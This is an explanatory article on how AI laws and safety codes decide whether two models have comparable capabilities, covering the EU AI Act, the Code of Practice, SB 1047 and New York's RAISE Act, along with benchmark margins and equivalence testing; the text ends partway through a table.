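# Deciding when two AI models have comparable capabilities for legal purposes

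## What it means to say that two models are comparable

Two AI models are comparable, for legal purposes, when their capabilities are close enough for a rule to treat them alike. Lawyers now have to compare models, as engineers have long done, because some laws, codes of practice and company safety policies attach duties to the result. The most important example is the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) says the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task. According to *Recital 111*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the heaviest duties fall on providers of models whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced ones.

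A wrong answer can be expensive for a provider. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their market access and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### The model and the system around it

An AI model is one part of the product that people use. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 official and technical documents. The paper defines a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and in early 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5. The EU AI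 Act makes a similar distinction, treating models as essential components that need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

Courts have already had to decide whether a fault lay in a model or in the application built on it. In the AlienChat case in China, which Sun and colleagues describe, the developers of a chat application were convicted of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce the material. Another application built on the same model might not have produced it.

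Models are hard to compare because a clause about models concerns the model alone, but testers can only observe a model as part of a larger system. They have to give it at least a prompt and some way to reply, and they usually add a scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. A scaffold for programming might let the model open files, run its own code and try again when the code fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that does better at arithmetic when it has access to a calculator, even though it hasn't learned any mathematics.

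A provider may offer several versions of a model under one name, such as one fine-tuned (trained further on extra data) for medical questions and another with stronger safeguards. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code through which providers can comply with the AI Act, therefore defines "model" in comparisons as a single version.

### Capabilities and scores

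A capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, while a score is its result on one test. People often treat a score as if it were a capability. This is usually harmless, but not when deciding whether two models are comparable for legal purposes.

Cognitive scientists make a similar distinction between competence and performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates it with a false-belief test, which checks whether a child understands that another person can believe something untrue. A child who understands this may still fail because the wording of the question confuses her. Similarly, a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer in the format a test requires. Yet the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers can show that it favours the right one. Neither a failed test nor a single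 success is therefore enough to prove whether a model has a capability.

Most scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. They work like the written part of a driving test, where every candidate faces equivalent questions and the same pass mark. According to *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), the reasoning is that if the conditions stay constant, any difference in results must come from the models. The paper also cautions that a result holds only for the particular items on the test. Full marks on road signs, for example, don't show that a driver can park.

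Benchmarks are also conventions. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adopts a definition in which a community of researchers typically chooses a benchmark as "a shared framework for comparing AI models". They choose it for their own reasons, so a benchmark that serves them well may have little to do with the danger a legislator had in mind.

A model's test results also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to bring out what the model can do. Weak elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities with no account of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on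 certain agentic tasks (tasks where the model acts over many steps). That result is from 2024 and covers a limited set of tasks. Where it holds, a comparison of two models that doesn't account for elicitation mostly measures how much effort each team of testers put in.

A model's score is usually a lower bound on its capabilities. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models with one simple scaffold and progressively larger budgets of text to work with. It presents its results as a conservative lower bound because a more elaborate set-up might produce better results from the same models.

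### Why a law would compare models

The most obvious purpose of comparing models is to catch a new model that is as powerful as those already under regulation. A rule can do this by setting a level of capability, defined by existing models, and covering any new model that is at least as capable. A list of dangerous models by name would be out of date within months. The AI Act works this way, as did a May 2024 draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that the draft covered models of "similar or greater performance" compared with a stated class of large models.

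Comparison can also reduce what a provider has to do. Suppose a provider has done a full risk assessment of one model, and its next model is a smaller, cheaper relative. Repeating the assessment would be expensive and would probably reveal nothing new. Under the Safety & Security Chapter, the provider can in some circumstances do less if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, the model it is compared with (the reference model). The capability question is then whether the new model is *no more* capable than the reference model. The harm from a mistake also falls on different people, since a regulator who wrongly includes a weak model burdens its developer with needless paperwork, while a provider who wrongly exempts a strong one exposes the public to an under-tested model.

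The remaining purpose is to stop people from avoiding a rule by copying a model. In distillation, a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists this along with other methods, such as pruning, which removes parts of a network, and quantization, which stores its numbers less precisely. All of them produce smaller models that keep much of the original's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. If a duty depends on how much the original cost to build, the copy may escape it. New York's RAISE Act at first covered distilled models, evidently to address this problem, but amendments in March 2026 removed that language. A comparison of capabilities would apply to the copy itself, however it was made.

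### Why training compute became the usual stand-in

In practice, most of these laws start with training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Under the AI Act, this includes the main training run, the generation of synthetic data and later fine-tuning. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in its top class; California, New York and Illinois use 10²⁶. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to reach the European threshold, and ten thousand such chips would take less than twelve days.

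Pilot licensing is a fair parallel. Aviation authorities require a minimum number of flying hours because hours are easy to check and pilots with more of them tend to be more skilled. They also require a flight test, because two pilots with the same logged hours can differ widely in skill.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the main case for counting operations. Training compute correlates with capability and risk, it is quantifiable, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, so its lawyers can know in advance whether the rules will apply. A model's capabilities generally can't be measured until the model exists, and even then the measurement is open to all the doubts above.

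Heim and Koessler recommended compute only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for the risk that the law is meant to address. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore advises against using compute to decide when a risky activity may go ahead. The link between compute and capability also weakens as developers learn to build equally capable models with fewer operations. Maldonado notes that under the AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A compute threshold therefore postpones the comparison of capabilities but doesn't remove the need for it.

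### Comparable at what, how, how nearly and when

Suppose model A is already regulated, and a regulator says a new model, B, is comparable to it. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, A scores 80% and B scores 74%. B's developer says six points is a clear gap. Nobody can yet say who is right, because the regulator's claim leaves four things unspecified.

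A claim that two models are comparable needs to specify what they are comparable at. GPQA-Diamond tests knowledge and reasoning in science. Bengio and colleagues describe present capabilities as "jagged", with models excelling at some hard tasks and failing at some easier ones. B might therefore nearly match A on science questions and still be far behind, or far ahead, at finding flaws in software. If the law is meant to address cyberattacks, the scores of 74 and 80 are close to irrelevant.

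If the regulator switches to a test of programming, the conditions of the test start to matter. One such test, SWE-bench Verified, is a set of 500 software problems. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing only the scaffold moved the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. If A's score came from a better scaffold, B could score ten points lower and still be equally capable. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what testers should specify. The list includes the model's name, its version and whether it has been fine-tuned, along with test conditions such as the settings, the tools and the limit on how much text the model may produce.

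The *margin* is the largest difference that still counts as comparable. Someone has to set it before testing begins, or each side will choose the margin that favors it once the scores are known. Six points on GPQA-Diamond is about twelve of its 198 questions. When Epoch AI ran one model, gpt-oss, on that benchmark with different prompts and randomness settings, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, those differences were not statistically significant. The gap between A and B in the example is therefore no larger than the variation in one real model's scores. With a margin of three points, the regulator's claim fails on these scores. With a margin of ten, it could succeed, although 198 questions may be too few to prove it.

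A comparison also needs a *date*. Suppose A was among the strongest models in the world in January, and a far stronger one came out in June. A model B that matches A would have matched the frontier in January but fallen short of it in June, even if neither A nor B had changed. Models do also change, since providers update them and testers find better ways to use them.

A fully specified claim might be that the version of B released on 3 March scores within five points of A on a named set of software-security tasks, with the same scaffold and computing budget for both, as of 1 June 2026. Unlike "B is comparable to A", this is specific enough for B's developer to check and, if it is wrong, to show where.

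### Three routes to an answer

The least demanding method is benchmark parity, in which testers run both models on the same benchmarks and check whether the scores fall within the margin. A more demanding method is comparison after equal elicitation, in which testers put comparable effort into getting the best out of each model before comparing the results. The third method is the uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with each model than without it.

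Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release test results do not reliably predict either a model's usefulness or its risk in the real world. This helps justify running uplift studies rather than relying on benchmark scores alone, even though uplift studies are slow and need human volunteers.

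## Find out what the legal clause asks

The wording of the rule determines which method fits a case and which result would settle it. Suppose a reference model scores 80 on an agreed test, the margin is three points, and three other models score 70, 80 and 90. A clause covering models *at least as capable* as the reference model applies to those that scored 80 and 90. A clause exempting models that are *no more capable* applies to those that scored 70 and 80. A clause about models of *similar* capability, if the word has its ordinary meaning, applies only to the model that scored 80.

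The right statistical test also depends on the wording. "At least" and "no more" require a one-sided comparison, in which a large difference in one direction doesn't matter. "Similar" requires an equivalence test, which has to rule out a large difference in either direction. Lawmakers have used all three relations, though their wording doesn't always match the one they needed.

| Relation | Clause | Status in December 2026 |
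|---|---|---|
| At least as capable | EU AI Act, Articles 3(64) and 51 | In force |
| At least as capable | California's SB 1047, April 2024 version, definition of a covered model | The bill's author cut it in June 2024 |
| No more capable | EU Code of Practice, Safety & Security Chapter, Appendix 2 | In use, but voluntary |
| No more capable | SB 1047, limited duty exemption | A committee abolished it in June 2024 |
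| Similar | SB 1047, March 2024 version, definition of a covered model | The April version replaced it |
| Similar | New York's RAISE Act, definition of distillation | New York repealed it in March 2026 |

### "Match or exceed" in the EU AI Act

The Act's top class is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A systemic risk is specific to the strongest models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on those models. Under Article 51 of the Act, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

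The definition requires a model to be at least as capable as a class of reference models, but it doesn't name any of them. It also gives no date, so the threshold rises whenever a developer releases a stronger model. It doesn't specify which capabilities count, or whether a model has to match the reference models in all of them. The word "recorded" probably limits the comparison to capabilities that someone has measured and documented. If so, an unreleased model couldn't serve as a reference model until its results were on record. On method, Article 51 adds only that the evaluation should rest on "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".

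For now, the presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP mostly determines which models count as having systemic risk, but it is becoming a poor match for the definition. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety & Security Chapter warned of this in 2025, in a statement that accompanied the European Commission's publication of the text. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, because the definition concerns the most advanced models. Yet they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, too many for all of them to be among the most advanced. The chairs suggested updating the threshold, exploring thresholds that take capability into account, and giving providers a rapid way to contest the presumption. Either of the last two changes would require the Commission to compare capabilities far more often.

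The Commission can also put a model in the top class by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The model must then have "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those in the main definition. Here "equivalent" can only sensibly mean "at least equivalent", since nobody would exclude a model for being too capable.

The clause may test something other than capability. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider when deciding whether a model has systemic risk. Only one deals directly with benchmarks and evaluations. The others are the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the model's market reach and the number of end users. The Act presumes that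 a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A popular but mediocre model could therefore be designated as having systemic risk without matching any leading model in any capability.

Article 51 and Recital 111 also differ on what the model has to be equivalent to. Article 51 refers back to high-impact capabilities, and so to the most advanced models. Recital 111 refers to capabilities or an impact equivalent to those "captured by the set threshold", which means models above 10²⁵ FLOP. If hundreds of models are above that threshold, the weakest of them is far easier to match than the most advanced. Recitals don't bind on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. A provider facing designation can therefore expect an argument about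 which comparison applies.

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amends the AI Act. The Council gave it final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation postpones the dates for high-risk systems, adds two prohibitions and gives new enforcement powers to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. The opening lines of its recitals mention many of the Act's articles but not Article 51, which suggests but doesn't prove that the comparison clause is unchanged. Article 51 still allows the Commission to make the clause more precise by supplementing the benchmarks and indicators as technology develops. Researchers have already proposed a scoring formula for this purpose.

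### "No more capable" in the EU Code of Practice

A provider already in the top class may want to show that its latest model adds no danger. Appendix 2 of the Safety & Security Chapter explains how, starting with the choice of a "safe reference model". The provider has to meet three conditions for each systemic risk:

1. The reference model came on to the market before the Chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the Chapter's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
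2. The provider has enough insight into the reference model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

Older models can meet the first condition without having gone through the Chapter's full assessment. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chairs named as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market in July 2025, can all qualify by date.

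The condition about insight is much stricter. The Chapter treats it as met for a provider's own models. For anyone else's model, the provider needs all the information that a full risk assessment would require, including its parameters. In practice, this rules out competitors' closed models, so most providers will have to compare a new model with one of their own.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it passes three further checks. The provider must not reasonably foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. The new model's scores on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of general capability, and of capabilities specific to the risk, must be "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. There must also be no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a materially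 higher risk. The clause requires the new model to be no more capable than the reference model, with extra conditions about safety, so the word "similarly" is misleading, and a far weaker model easily passes the benchmark check.

The appendix contains two opposing allowances. A provider may disregard a minor increase in capability if it produces no material increase in risk. But the provider must also allow for uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information about the reference model, "by incorporating a sufficiently wide safety margin". Noise in a benchmark calls for a wider margin, even though it also makes a small excess easy to dismiss as error. The appendix gives no figure for either the minor increase or the safety margin. Because the clause says "all", each added benchmark gives a model that is truly equal to its reference another chance to fail by bad luck.

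A provider need not bring in independent external evaluators for a model with the status (Appendix 3.5). It also need not publish a summary of its report on that model or, if all its models have the status, a summary of its overall safety framework (Measure 10.2).

However, Appendix 2 grants the status risk by risk. The Chapter specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A model might qualify for the first risk but not for cyber offence. Measure 10.2 doesn't mention individual risks, so it isn't clear whether such a model is exempt from the publication requirement. The cautious reading is that it isn't, because an exemption would leave the public uninformed about the one risk that had grown.

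A model can also lose the status without being changed. If the reference model stops qualifying as safe, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

The Chapter's glossary separately defines a "similar model" as one "assumed to have materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances". Propensities are a model's tendencies, and affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, such as using tools. The assumption can be based on available information, without testing. The term applies, for example, when a provider planning its own tests has to consider how similar models are already in use. Meeting this definition doesn't show that a model is "similarly safe", even though the two terms sound interchangeable.

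### California's limited duty exemption

The April 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contained an earlier version of the same idea. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" if it reasonably excluded the possibility that its model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability. Such capabilities included making it significantly easier to build a weapon that causes mass casualties, or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

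As a short cut, the developer could claim the exemption by comparison if the new model would have "lower performance on all benchmarks" relevant to the bill's scope, and no greater general capability, than a suitable reference model. The reference model could be either one outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or another exempt model. The developer had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

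This was stricter than the European test in one respect and looser in another. A model that tied with its reference model on a single benchmark would have failed in California, whereas the Code accepts equal scores. But California allowed an exempt model to serve as the reference for the next one. That was fairly safe because each model had to score lower than the last on every benchmark, so scores could only fall along a chain of exemptions. The Code allows minor increases, so capabilities could rise slowly along a similar chain, with ten successive models each slightly stronger than the one before. The Code guards against this by requiring that a newer reference model has itself completed the full assessment.

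In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) set out amendments to abolish the exemption, which was gone by the end of the summer. The committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which complained of a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer had to train a model to learn whether it qualified, but couldn't train it until it knew. This was overstated, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes another route, in which a developer put safeguards in place, trained the model, tested it and then made the determination. The Chamber was right, though, that nobody could do a benchmark comparison before training, so a developer claiming the exemption at that stage had to predict how the model would perform.

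The committee's other reason was that the bill treated models above a certain level of compute as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. But the committee conceded in the same analysis that models trained with 10²⁶ operations might turn out to be harmless. If so, the bill needed some way to exempt them. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the exemption did this well, since a developer only had to point out that its model was behind others already known to be safe. *Thoughts on SB 1047* likewise concluded that removing the exemption made the bill more costly without improving safety. Both arguments depend on developers being able to make the comparison reliably.

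### "Similar" in California and New York

SB 1047 also defined the models it covered partly by comparison. The Senate Judiciary Committee summarised the March 2024 version as covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, plus any that could reasonably be expected to have "similar performance capabilities". Read literally, "similar" excludes a model much better than the reference model. Most such models would have used enough compute to be covered anyway, but an unusually efficient one might not have.

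By 16 April the wording had changed to "similar or greater performance". The clause now covered any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Performance was to be measured with "benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading models.

Because the bill fixed the year, its standard would have stayed at the 2024 level while developers learned to reach it with less compute, so the bill would have covered more models over time. The standard in the European definition instead rises as the most advanced models improve.

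But the clause was hard to apply because its reference model didn't exist. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used only about a tenth of the necessary compute. A developer would have had to compare its planned model with an estimate of a hypothetical model's performance. An industry coalition writing through its trade association, SIIA (2024), objected that it wasn't clear which models the clause would cover, and it was right on this point.

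The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, cut the clause in June 2024. He kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics had feared that the comparison would gradually bring in smaller models. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* reports that he told a town hall he wanted the bill to be "light touch".

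Vagueness and breadth are different complaints. Lawmakers could have fixed the vagueness by naming a reference model and a set of tests. They made the clause broad on purpose, because a small model that performs like a large one can do the same harm.

The replacement had the opposite tendency. Mowshowitz cited an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10²⁶ operations might cost about $70 million. At that price, a developer could buy about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations before reaching $100 million, and that number would rise as computing became cheaper. The bill would have covered fewer models of a given strength each year, but the governor vetoed it.

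California's later law, SB 53, does not rely on comparison. The Assembly committee's analysis of *SB 53* notes an amendment that excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. The state's Department of Technology is to recommend changes of scope each year. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) lists what the department has to consider, including how easily developers can tell whether the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Any future comparison clause could fairly be tested against those two requirements, both of which the 2024 wording would have failed.

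New York used "similar" for a narrower purpose. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities as the larger". It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the new model's compute cost more than $5 million.

Under that definition, if a distilled model turned out clearly weaker than its teacher, its developer could argue that no distillation had taken place in the legal sense and so the model wasn't covered. A prosecutor might reply that the definition describes the aim of the technique, not its result. The Act didn't settle the point. It gave no benchmark, margin or date for deciding how similar the two models had to be, and it didn't explain how "similar" differed from "equivalent". Distillation often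 preserves some capabilities better than others, so both sides would have had grounds for their arguments.

The clause was short-lived. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She was criticizing the bill as a whole, not distillation in particular. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

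The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), repealed the old article and defined a frontier model by compute alone. That total includes compute used for fine-tuning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. But a student model trained from scratch isn't obviously a changed version of its teacher model, so a developer could argue that only the student's own training counts. That argument would exclude most distilled models from the law, however capable they were.

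### When a company's own comparison becomes binding

Companies also write comparison clauses into their own safety policies. Such a clause might let a developer relax a safeguard once a rival has released a comparable model without it, on the reasoning that one company's restraint no longer protects anyone. Because the policy is voluntary, the company can decide later how to interpret the clause.

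From 1 January 2027, New York's amended RAISE Act will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to follow the framework and $3 million for later ones. California's SB 53 requires an identical framework and caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

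Suppose a developer drops a safeguard because a rival's model is "comparable", and the attorney general asks how it knew. The statute doesn't define the word, so the standard comes from the company's own framework. If the framework specifies benchmarks and a margin, an outsider can check whether the company followed it. If it refers only to "comparable capabilities", the company has much more room to defend its decision, so a cautious legal department has a reason to write vaguely. The Act limits this vagueness a little by requiring frameworks to describe in detail how the company assesses dangerous capabilities. A company may also rewrite its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

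The Act also requires a comparison between a model and its earlier version. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. Its framework must explain how it decides when a modification is substantial, so the developer again sets the test that applies to it.

### From a clause to a claim that testers can check

The following steps turn any of these texts into a claim that a test could show to be wrong.

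1. Copy the operative words from the version in force on the relevant date. SB 1047's clause changed at least twice in three months.
2. Identify the relation, and write down which result would defeat the claim. Go by what the clause does, since "similarly safe" and "equivalent" both turned out to be one-sided.
3. Name the reference model, including its version. If the clause refers to a class, list the members of that class on a fixed date.
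4. List the capabilities that the clause covers, and separate general ones from those tied to a particular harm.
5. Note any test conditions that the text lays down, then specify the rest, including the scaffold and computing budget.
6. Find the words that allow for small differences, and replace them with a margin before anyone sees the scores.
7. Set aside every condition that a capability test can't settle, so that somebody deals with it separately.

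Suppose a provider wants model B, a smaller relative of its fully assessed model A, to count as "similarly safe or safer" for cyber offence. Under Appendix 2.2, B must be "no more capable" than A. The provider might claim that, on 1 February 2027, version 1.0 of B scores no higher than version 2.1 of A, within a stated margin, on each of four named benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks measure general capability and two measure cyber offence, and both models have the same scaffold and computing budget.

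| Benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| General capability 1 | 66 | 61 |
| General capability 2 | 74 | 70 |
| Finding software flaws | 49 | 44 |
| Exploiting software flaws | 31 | 33 |

B scores two points higher on the last benchmark, so the claim depends on the allowances in the legal text. The provider could argue that the two points are measurement error, which it would have to support with statistics and perhaps more test questions. Or it could accept that B is slightly better at exploiting flaws and argue that this adds no material risk, which would require security specialists to examine how much the additional successes would help an attacker. The provider should decide before testing which evidence it would rely on.

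Even four lower scores wouldn't be enough. Suppose customers can use A only through the provider's servers, but the provider plans to publish B's parameters. Anyone could then remove B's safeguards, and the provider could no longer cut off a user planning an attack. Harm could therefore come about in a materially different way, which no benchmark score would show.

Article 51 requires more interpretation. Suppose a developer trains model C with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, too little for the presumption to apply, and the Commission wants to know whether C is nevertheless at least as capable as the most advanced models. An evaluator lists three leading models, P, Q and R, and tests them and C in three fields.

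| Model | Mathematics | Software | Languages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 92 | 80 | 85 | 85.7 |
| Q | 84 | 90 | 82 | 85.3 |
| R | 83 | 81 | 91 | 85.0 |
| C | 82 | 79 | 86 | 82.3 |

If a model had to match the best result in every field, P, Q and R would all fail, and the class of most advanced models would be empty. If matching a leader in any one field were enough, a model that was good only at translation would have the heaviest duties under the Act. An overall measure avoids both results. The simple average used here is only a stand-in for a properly constructed measure.

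With a margin of three points, and ignoring measurement error, C is close enough to R, which is 2.7 points ahead, but not to P, which is 3.4 points ahead. C's legal position depends on whether it has to match the strongest model on the list or only the weakest. The Act refers to the most advanced "models", in the plural, and the chairs expected 5 to 15 providers to have these duties. Both facts favour comparison with the weakest. But the result then depends on the length of the list, because adding a fourth, slightly weaker model would lower the score that C and every other model near it would need. The claim should therefore name P, Q and R, give the date of the list and explain why it stops at three.

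## Set the margin and the statistical test

The finding that model C came within three points of R does not account for measurement error. A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, and a different sample would have produced slightly different scores. The *standard error* measures how much the gap between two models' scores typically varies from one sample to another.

Take models A and B, which scored 80% and 74% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. Suppose they disagree on 40 of those questions, with only A right on 26 and only B right on 14. The gap is 12 questions, or 6.1 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.2 points (the square root of 40, divided by 198). A conventional significance test checks whether a gap this large would be surprising if the models were equally capable. The gap is 1.9 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the test finds no significant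 difference.

The results are compatible with the two models being equal, but also with B being 12 points behind, so they don't show that the models are comparable. The test had too few questions to distinguish these cases. With few enough questions, a test would detect no difference between almost any two models.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had a numerical margin set in advance. The paper also reanalysed 1,707 public comparisons of this kind. At a margin of two points, about 71% showed neither equivalence nor a detectable difference.

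A rule that calls two models comparable unless a test finds a difference has an unstated margin, which grows with the measurement error. Suppose a provider has to show that its new model is no more capable than an old one, but the new model actually scores five percentage points higher. If one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of questions, a one-sided significance test with 50 questions misses the improvement about 80% of the time. With 2,000 questions, it misses the improvement less than once in 1,000 times. The rule therefore gives providers an incentive to run the smallest and noisiest test that the regulator will accept.

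### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption by presuming that the models differ by at least the margin unless the evidence shows otherwise. The standard method is a pair of one-sided tests. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) compares this method with the drug industry's practice of testing for no difference. With a margin of ten points, the method works as follows for A and B.

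1. Fix the margin, the error rate and the exact test before anyone sees the scores.
2. Give both models the same questions, and count those that only one model gets right.
3. Calculate the gap and its standard error. Here B is 6.1 points behind, with a standard error of 3.2.
4. Test whether B could be ten or more points *behind*. The observed gap is 3.9 points better than that, or 1.2 standard errors. A 5% error rate requires 1.645, so B fails.
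5. Test whether B could be ten or more points *ahead*. The observed gap is 16.1 points short of that, or 5 standard errors, so B passes.
6. Declare the models equivalent only if both tests succeed. A and B aren't shown to be equivalent.

A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. B's interval runs from 11.3 points behind to 0.8 points behind, so one end falls outside. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at its own end. Running two tests usually raises the chance of a false positive, but *Multiple testing* (2026) explains why this pair needs no correction. B can't be both ten points behind and ten points ahead, so at most one of the two presumptions can be true.

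The choice of test matters in step 1 because different tests can disagree on close cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied four tests to seven pairs of models that were within two points of each other on a public leaderboard. All four showed no significant difference for six of the pairs. For the seventh, one test gave a p-value of 0.049, which is significant at the 5% level, and another gave 0.054, which isn't.

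Most of the legal clauses need only one of the two tests.

| Claim about B | What the 90% interval must show | Result with a ten-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| At least as capable as A ("match or exceed") | B is less than ten points behind | Not shown |
| No more capable than A | B is less than ten points ahead | Shown |
| Similar to A | Both | Not shown |

On these scores, A could serve as B's reference model under a "no more capable" clause, even with no margin, because the whole interval lies below zero. But a regulator couldn't use the same scores to prove that B matches A. Failing to prove a match doesn't prove that B falls short, since the interval also includes gaps of well under ten points. The law has to specify which side loses when a test is inconclusive.

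Using a full equivalence test for a one-sided clause can produce absurd results. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a language model can replace a human who labels data. The test is one-sided because an equivalence test would reject a model for being more reliable than the human labelers. Under the AI Act, an equivalence test would similarly excuse a model from the heaviest duties for being too far ahead of its rivals.

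A one-sided test still needs a margin. Without one, B would have to be demonstrably better than A to count as matching it. If B were exactly as capable as A, it would pass only 5% of the time, however many questions the testers used.

### How many questions a margin needs

The number of questions depends on the margin, the error rates and how often the models disagree. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about the gap between them. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give a formula for the number of training runs needed to compare two training methods. A law usually compares two finished models, so questions take the place of runs, and the formula becomes:

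n = d × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ m²

Here n is the number of questions, d is the fraction on which the models disagree, and m is the margin, also written as a fraction. The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate, the chance of passing a model that is exactly at the margin. The 1.282 comes from aiming for 80% *power*, meaning that two truly equal models should pass 80% of the time. The 20% chance that they fail is split between the two tests, 10% each.

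If the models disagree on 20% of questions and the margin is three points, the number of questions required is 0.2 × 8.56 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,900. A one-sided comparison requires about 1,370, because the 20% chance of a false negative falls entirely on one test instead of being split between two, so 0.842 replaces 1.282. The table gives the smallest margin that a test of each size can support.

| Questions | Standard error (points) | Margin for an equivalence test | Margin for a one-sided comparison |
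|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.3 | 19 | 16 |
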